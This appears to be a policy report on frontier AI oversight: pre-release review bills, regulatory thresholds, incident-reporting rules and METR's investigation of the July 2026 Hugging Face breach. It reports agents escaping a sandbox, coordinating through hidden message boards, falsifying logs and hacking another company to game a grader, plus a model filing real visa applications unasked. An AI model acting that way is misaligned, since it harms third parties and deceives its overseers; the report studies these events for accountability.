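Gottheimer announced his own bill on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would require a review before release. The Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models, working with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before first releasing a model, or deploying it after substantial changes, the developer would have to give the NSA the model and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider search than the June order provides for.

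The NSA would have 30 days to review the system, with one possible extension of 30 more. If it objected, it would make recommendations, and the developer would generally have to carry them out before deploying. If the government did not finish its review in time, the developer could deploy.

Under that default, a shortage of review staff can lead to unreviewed releases instead of longer waits for developers. Suppose the NSA has two teams, each needing 30 days to examine one model, and five developers submit models on 1 March. The teams finish two by 31 March and, if the NSA extends the other reviews, two more by 30 April. The fifth developer can then release its model unreviewed. With only one team, three of the five models can be released unreviewed. No developer waits longer than 60 days in either case, so the shortage doesn't create a growing queue that might prompt complaints.

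Under the opposite default, no model ships until the reviewer approves it, so the fifth developer in the example would wait until 30 May. With one team, the last would wait until late July. Such delays are expensive, but they give the companies a reason to ask Congress for more reviewers. Under Gottheimer's default, a company in a hurry does better when the NSA is understaffed, and it might time its submission for a busy month. A future Congress could also make the review meaningless by cutting its budget, without changing the law.

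There is a serious argument for the default. Without a deadline, an agency can block a model by never finishing its review, and after June 2026 developers have reason to fear officials who hold back a product without giving a clear standard. A deadline also forces reviewers to concentrate on the most dangerous questions. The default would be better if the government had to announce which models were released because time ran out, since customers could not otherwise tell them from models that passed.

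Gottheimer prefers the NSA to private verifiers because outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The point about clearances is strong, because a private firm may not be allowed to know which weapons information is secret, so it can't always judge how much a model reveals. Capacity is a weaker argument, because the bill would not need its default if the NSA were sure to have enough people.

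The FRONTIER Act deals with a shortage of verifiers differently, by postponing the duty to hire one. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first licence for one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If no verifier qualifies, the duty never starts. Once one does, the year begins for every very large developer, even if that verifier can serve only one client. Under a literal reading, the others could then face penalties for not hiring a verifier when none was available.

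### Federal or state reviewers

Members of Congress disagree about whether states should be able to appoint their own reviewers. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI safety. Supporters of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, want developers to answer to one set of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

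The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would have barred states from regulating how developers build models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress extended it. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would not have affected state laws on what happens after deployment or laws of general application. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, has a narrower ban with no end date. That ban covers what developers must disclose about catastrophic risk, what outside bodies may audit or verify, and which incidents developers must report.

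Under that ban, a state could not newly require developers to submit to a state-approved auditor. It could still regulate hospitals, employers and other deployers, and set conditions for the AI that its own agencies buy. Under the federal scheme, verifiers would do the reviewing, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive their reports and sue developers that break the rules, though the federal attorney general could take over a case.

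The bill would stop states from adding reviewers before the federal ones exist. It sets no separate start date for the ban on state rules, so the ban would begin at enactment, while the annual audits would not start for a year. The verifiers would come later still. Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, and the first report may take another six months, for a total of about two years plus however long the licensing takes.

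Neither bill has become law. On 23 July the House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and then its Science Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so a state could still demand a stricter review. It would also add audits of companies whose AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

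The American AI Security Act is with the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which probably helps Trahan's version on preemption. But Trump would still have to sign any bill, and he has resisted new AI safety rules.

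### The British division of labour

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models when developers agree to it. AISI has no statutory power to demand a model or delay its release. If its testers object, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer decides whether to release the model. Regulators each cover their own field, whether or not AI is involved. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks and investment firms, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, and Ofcom oversees online platforms. No general AI statute assigns cases among them.

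A sector regulator's involvement depends on what an AI system is used for. Suppose a London bank uses an AI agent to move customers' savings between accounts, and the agent starts locking pensioners' money into products they can't leave. The FCA already supervises the bank and understands the products, and it can act against the bank without deciding whether the agent is "high-risk" or how much computing power went into the underlying model. But the FCA would normally step in after the agent had begun to make mistakes, and its ordinary powers concern the bank. If a change to the underlying model caused the behaviour, the FCA might not supervise the company that made the change.

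Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, treat this as a general weakness. Reed, a law professor in London, and his students examined British rules on online platforms, data protection and finance, with funding from Microsoft. Those rules rest on the assumption that a regulated firm knows what risks it is taking and can control them. With AI agents, firms further up the supply chain hold much of that knowledge. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not what a bank will use it for, the firm that adapts the model knows a little of each, and the bank knows its customers but perhaps not the model's faults. Commercial secrecy keeps them from sharing what they know. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which the paper quotes, also recognises a potential gap between what AI does and the regulator's ability to find a responsible person.

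The paper proposes bringing developers and intermediaries under regulation while keeping the regulated firm primarily responsible. That would help the FCA get information but would not give the regulator anyone able to interpret it. AISI has specialists who can do that, but no general statute lets the FCA refer a case to AISI or requires AISI to accept one.

British law provides for checks before use in some fields. Reed and colleagues cite the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up certification for self-driving vehicles and their operators, including what is in effect a driving test for the vehicle. Such a test works because a car's purpose is clear. It would be much harder to design one for a general-purpose model that can both write software and give medical advice.

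In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact's subjects include human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Even if other governments agree to the checks, Britain would still have to decide which body carries them out.

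### How a firm could stay below each trigger

Any numerical threshold gives companies a reason to stay just under it. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations guards against the simplest method by counting fine-tuning and other later training along with the original run. But it does not mention the computing power used to train a different model whose outputs become training data. Through this technique, known as distillation, a firm could give a small model much of a large model's ability with far fewer counted operations. The drafters knew about distillation, because an emergency order against a model would also cover later models trained largely on its outputs, but they did not include the same language in the definition.

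The Under Secretary would review the threshold every two years, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware, and could raise it but not lower it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

The revenue test leaves a wider gap, because a company counts as large or very large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending figures. A laboratory that raises $15 billion from investors, spends $12 billion on AI over three years and sells nothing would be neither, so it would need no published safety plan, annual audit or verifier. If it used its model only in-house, its main duty would be to report critical safety incidents, which it would have to identify itself. The sponsors presumably wanted to spare start-ups, but a company with $12 billion to spend is not a typical start-up. The wording on affiliates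 also covers control "through an intermediary" without mentioning direct ownership, which is probably a drafting error, but one that a company could exploit.

Capability is a better trigger for review in principle, since a developer that makes its model worse at hacking has served the rule's purpose. But the model might only appear worse. A developer could submit a version with weak cyber skills and restore them in a later update, which is why Gottheimer's bill would require a new review after substantial changes. Keeping the tests classified, as the June order does, makes them harder to train against, but a firm that wants to comply can't know whether its model is covered without asking the government. A company could also avoid review by keeping a powerful model for its own use, because the NSA's review under the bill begins with release or deployment.

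A firm can avoid review under a voluntary scheme by declining to take part. The main deterrent is fear of what officials might do next, and a small developer unknown in Washington has less to fear than Anthropic did.

| Trigger | Where it appears | How a firm could stay below it | What limits this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | FRONTIER Act: more than 10^26 operations in training | Train a smaller model on a larger model's answers | Later training counts towards the total; emergency orders reach derived models |
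| Revenue and spending | FRONTIER Act: verifier required above $5 billion in revenue and from $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Keep revenue low, for example by using the model only in-house | Affiliates' figures count; duty to report critical safety incidents remains |
| Capability | June order (cyber); American AI Security Act (cyber, chemical, biological, radiological) | Submit a weakened model and strengthen it later, or never release it | Under the bill, new review after substantial changes; under the order, secret tests |
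| Voluntary submission | June order, White House Accord, AISI testing | Decline to take part | Informal pressure and, in the US, the threat of export controls |

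## Where must AI incidents be reported, and which ones fall through?

Testing before release misses some faults, and after release an authority usually learns of a failure only when somebody reports it. The body that receives the report is the first to handle the case, so reporting rules also determine where cases go. Most of the rules now in force apply only after a death, an injury or very large-scale damage, none of which occurred in one of the most widely discussed AI incidents of 2026.

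### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its AI agents could hack. The agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the outside world. By OpenAI's account, which CFO Dive summarised, they escaped, reached the internet and exploited a vulnerability to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the outside evaluator METR later established that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left secret messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Some falsified parts of their own activity logs.

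The agents were apparently trying to do better on the test. KQED, a public broadcaster, noted that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026), a trade publication, dates Hugging Face's public disclosure to 16 July and OpenAI's to 21 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the test used a model OpenAI had not yet released.

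### Two reporting duties in the EU

The AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

A death in the triage example would trigger the first duty, in Article 73. This duty covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. As soon as the provider has established a probable link between its system and the harm, it must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It has at most 15 days to report, ten if someone died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or amounts to a widespread infringement across several countries.

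Article 73, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, seems to have no practical effect until the delayed rules start to apply in December 2027. Even then, it would not cover the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not put them to any of the listed uses.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, gives providers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

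The five-day category is the closest match for the Hugging Face breach. The five days run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which in July was days after the victim had stopped the attack. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to, because the Act's duties concern models on the EU market and the model in the test was unreleased. GovAI's main complaint is that, after notification, EU rules do not require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

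### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The deadline is 15 days from discovery, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer can send the urgent report to any authority appropriate to the incident, such as a police force, so it has to work out the right recipient when it has the least time.

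Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

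A California Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He was plainly right about the first three categories, since nobody was known to have died or been hurt. The fourth is a closer call because the agents falsified logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. But a regulator would also have to show that the episode raised the risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths, which is hard when the victim stopped the break-in.

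OpenAI now seems to think SB 53 is too narrow. According to the technology commentator Goryachev, the company asked California's lawmakers on 22 August to extend the law's monitoring to models still in training and evaluation, although it had opposed an earlier version of the law.

Under SB 53, members of the public as well as developers can report incidents through a portal run by Cal OES, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report. The state may also accept federal rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not require that California receive copies of reports filed under those rules. A future federal regime could therefore leave the state with no reports on companies in its own territory.

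New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a large developer determines that an incident has occurred. Reports go to DIGIT, a new agency that monitors incidents and enforces the law (Matias and Zhang 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). The duties start on 1 January 2027, so they did not cover the July breach. Even if they had, the result would probably have been the same, because the Act's definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's.

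### Two bills in Congress

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. CNA explained in September that ordinary business law covers only some cases. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state also requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

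The bill that would go furthest towards filling this gap is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June. A developer would have seven days to report to the Commerce Department once it knew or reasonably believed that "reportable activity" had occurred. The term covers models that show signs of trying to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. It also covers the theft of model weights, and abilities that could materially help with cyberattacks or with building weapons of mass destruction. A developer might therefore have to report what a model can do even if nothing has gone wrong. Commerce would decide within 180 days which models and developers the duty covers.

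The bill exempts behaviour in tests from reporting only if the test alone elicited it, the developer designed the test to elicit it, the model was not in production, and the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The Hugging Face breach probably fails the first two conditions, because OpenAI set out to measure hacking inside a sandbox and the agents left the sandbox without being told to. If Commerce had designated the model, OpenAI would have had a week to report the breach.

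The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Moran sponsors with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It is narrower, covering only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Reportable incidents include interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. After an incident, the department could order a company to suspend or shut down the system.

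Agents that falsify their logs seem to be concealing something from a monitor, but the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That may exclude the Hugging Face breach, which Lieu and Moran cited when they announced the bill on 23 July, because the breach began inside a structured test of a model that OpenAI was not offering to customers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the breach stopped being red-teaming once the agents reached another company's servers. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and a developer facing penalties of up to $2 million a day would rely on that phrase. The mismatch between the bill and the breach looks accidental, since the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

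Neither bill has advanced. The Incident Reporting Act has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and the Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | The Hugging Face breach |
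|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Outside its scope |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that has systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | OpenAI notified EU authorities |
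| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, any appropriate authority | Below the threshold, according to a state official |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT | Came before the duties start |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous behaviour or abilities, stolen weights, some near misses | 7 days | Commerce Department | Probably reportable |
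| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Loss of control, concealment, interference with shutdown, mass harm | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Probably exempt as structured testing |

### Control incidents and near misses

In October, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.) The document defines a *control incident* as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The definition applies whether the agent was in training, in a test or in use, and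 whether or not anybody outside the company was harmed.

A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system. An incident can be both, as at Hugging Face, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or sends unauthorised messages causes a control incident without hacking anything.

Whether an action was "uninstructed" can be contentious. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argued that in July a system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI did ask for hacking, but under the October definition an operator's controls can be implicit, and a sandbox is a clear enough sign of where the hacking was supposed to stop. If OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging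 Face, the attack would have been a crime but not a control incident.

A milder case that Anthropic disclosed in October fits the definition better than it fits any statute. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government. California's reporting threshold is far too high to have required that report.

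The guidance excludes actions that an attacker directs. If hidden text on a web page caused a company's agent to send money to a stranger, the agencies would treat this as an instructed action, even though the operator never gave the instruction. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. The objection is fair from the victim's side, because the money is gone either way. But a tricked agent and an agent that exceeded its task on its own need different fixes, so there is good reason to count them separately, provided that somebody collects both kinds of report.

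A *control near miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Moran's bill defines a near miss more narrowly, as a case where serious harm was reasonably likely and luck, or somebody else's conduct, prevented it. Under this clause, a developer must report that its model gave a merely curious student workable instructions for a pathogen, but not that its filter blocked the answer. This spares companies from reporting every success of their safeguards, but Commerce would not learn which safeguards came under the most strain.

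Reporting is the last stage of the guidance. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should first notify the parties whose systems their agents compromised, then make any legally required reports, and then voluntarily share information on incidents and near misses with CAISI (now renamed CAISSI) and the NSA. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it entered.

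MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, made a broader demand in October, saying that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer notes that the task force is also looking at jailbreaks, which the October guidance largely leaves out. Congress has not passed a law that penalizes companies for failing to comply, so for now the demand depends on the same informal pressure as the administration's reviews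 of new models.

A developer cannot report an incident it doesn't know about, even under a duty to disclose immediately. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, but a deadline of seven or 15 days would have started only at discovery. According to the TechRadar piece, OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one by its Gemini model. Better monitoring would have shortened these delays more than tighter deadlines, which would have saved little time. The October guidance, which asks companies to watch agents' actions and reasoning in real time, is aimed at the delay before discovery.

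### Who should receive the reports

How a reporting system works depends heavily on who runs it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, from nuclear power, aviation and dams to pharmaceuticals and healthcare. They classify each system along seven dimensions:

- its policy goal;
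- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, security or rights incidents;
- how close to actual harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether reporters are anonymous;
- what the recipient does afterwards.

The goal of an incident reporting system shapes most of its design. The system can aim at learning, so that other companies avoid the same failure, or at accountability, so that someone answers for the harm. Few systems do both, because the aims conflict. An engineer who expects a fine has reason to describe a failure as briefly as possible, while a regulator that promises never to act on reports gives up a way to punish those responsible.

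In aviation, serious harm and everyday hazards are reported separately. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots and other staff can send confidential reports of hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA, an agency with no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement except in certain cases. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

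Copying that design does not guarantee the same result. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also with NASA, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would be more like the railways, because they compete fiercely, guard technical information and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme.

Mandatory systems usually require severe harm to be reported to a regulator, and there is some evidence that they change behaviour. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The same study found that where states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints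 about data breaches. The Kill Switch Act does not define "structured testing", which could create a similar loophole.

Reports of near misses are mostly useful for learning, since there is little to punish. Near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A regime that only requires reports after deaths misses most of the evidence, so GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and a trial of "safe harbour" protections for companies that come forward early.

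Moran's bill is meant to combine the two aims. Reporting would be compulsory, but nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that developer. These protections should encourage candour. Officials could still use the information to respond to a danger, and prosecutors could rely on facts they obtained independently. But if a report revealed a weak safeguard that posed no immediate danger, Commerce could not use the report to make the company fix it.

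The October guidance is closer to the aviation model, because its voluntary reports go to NIST, which is not a regulator. However, NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June after a tip about a jailbreak. That might well make a company hesitate to report a similar weakness to NIST, whereas no airline had to worry about what else NASA might do. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* has a similar difficulty, because it describes a voluntary programme in which NIST would collect reports of AI flaws and maintain a national database.

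Finding the right office is also a problem. For chemical spills and railway accidents, the US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports and passes them to the responsible agency, but AI has no equivalent. After another breach like July's, a developer might have to consider the AI Office, California, New York, federal cyber authorities, the White House task force and the voluntary channels at NIST and the NSA, each with its own definition of an incident. A single intake office would spare victims, who are even less likely than developers to know the rules, from having to choose.

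### Agents and open models outside the largest firms

All of these regimes rely mainly on developers of large models to report incidents. Matias and Zhang, writing for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that this misses much of the risk. New York defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, but an agent's danger also depends on how independently it works, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. A small model with access to a company's bank account can do damage that a much larger model in a chat window cannot.

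By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Meta's agent system, Muse, quickly passed four million users after its release in September. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. This was an experiment, so it shows that such worms are possible but not how often they occur.

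Open models make reporting even harder because developers can't see what goes wrong when people download and run them privately. Matias and Zhang would therefore spread reporting across the whole supply chain, base the criteria on autonomy, context and tools, and build infrastructure to make reporting cheaper. They also want common standards so that incident reports are easier to compare.

This argument is strong on who holds the information, but it doesn't settle who should have a legal duty to report it. A criminal who runs a worm will not file a report, and requiring one from every small business whose agent sends a wrong email would obscure the few reports that matter. Wei and Heim warn that setting the reporting threshold too low can overwhelm a reporting system. A mandatory duty for companies that deploy agents in dangerous settings, with a voluntary channel for everyone else, would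 avoid the worst of both problems. As introduced, though, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding such duties for AI developers, which could stop New York from adopting part of the proposal.

Pesticide reporting is a precedent for tracking scattered harm. Information comes from poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments, since the manufacturer rarely sees the farm worker who falls ill. For an AI reporting system, companies that sell AI directly to the public would be an obvious addition to these sources. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency.

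## Who should investigate a serious AI incident?

Once an authority receives a report of an AI incident, somebody still has to find out why it happened. After the Hugging Face breach, the explanations of the agents' behaviour came from OpenAI's staff and three outsiders OpenAI had invited. A regulator with a legal right to the records, or an independent board like the one that investigates plane crashes in the United States, could have investigated instead.

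### The developer

The developer usually sees the most. OpenAI had the agents' logs, the model, its training history and the engineers who set up the test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company's account runs from before the attack to the days after it, a longer period than the outsiders covered. A company that investigates itself can also disclose embarrassing findings. On 5 August, OpenAI said at the Black Hat security conference that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after Hugging Face had shut them out.

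But nobody outside the company could check most of this. OpenAI decided what to look for and what to publish, knowing the answers might be used against it in court. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but a firm the company picks is only a partial check. A developer also can't investigate what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

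A developer can order its employees to answer questions, but it can't order anyone else to. In July, the agents also took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented. OpenAI would have needed cooperation from that customer and from Hugging Face to learn what the agents did on their systems.

Victims depend on the developer to tell them about an incident. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI was late to tell Australia that its agents had breached a government statistics portal, and sent the message to a general email inbox.

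### METR's six days at OpenAI

In late July METR called for companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases more deeply. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted these investigations to establish what "motives" drove the agents and how training had produced them. Ideally, in METR's view, independent researchers would run the investigations or at least review them.

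METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe its terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They had seven questions to answer:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI meant to release them;
- what instructions the agents had;
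- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last question, and the others resemble ones that METR had proposed for such inquiries. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

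The original plan was for a two-day visit. For that visit and a second one in early August, the team worked mainly from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set might be incomplete. OpenAI invited them back for two more days in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It chose these by a simpler rule, taking any run of the test from the right week whose log mentioned the main message board.

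The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, an internal prototype that OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

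The report came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. Its explanation begins with a flaw in the test, ExploitGym. Each task asks an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a secret string, the "flag", as proof. The designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not let anyone in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in the software store from which they all installed packages.

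Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flag without breaking into anything. They did not use it because they believed a grader would read their logs and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Much of what followed was an attempt to defeat this check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

The attack on Hugging Face was part of this effort. The team used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in the grader or its source code. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked entries, in which the log showed one command while the agent ran another. All the fakes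 the team found were small trials.

These findings point to specific repairs. A developer can remove impossible tasks from its tests or give agents an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done, and it can stop agents from passing messages through the software store. An authority that knew only that agents had broken into another company would probably have asked only for stronger sandboxes.

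### What METR could not settle

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited the team to the seven questions. The team explained why the agents attacked Hugging Face that week, but did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents did, or whether the planned fixes were any good.

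The evidence had gaps too. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran it, so they could have edited or deleted messages. The investigators think this is unlikely but couldn't rule it out. They also never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

The biggest weakness was in the analysis. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the team had to hand most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI makes that model, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents once overlooked a large amount of data and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent using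 stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, without making clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Repeating the work with another developer's model would have been a good check, though OpenAI would have had to show its transcripts to a competitor's system.

OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. It let the team quote the agents' raw reasoning only 30 times, while the private version of the report had more than 100 such quotations. In return, METR could state whether the redactions mattered, and it said that none were important to its conclusions except those it marked. The right to make such a statement is a sensible protection that other evaluators should copy.

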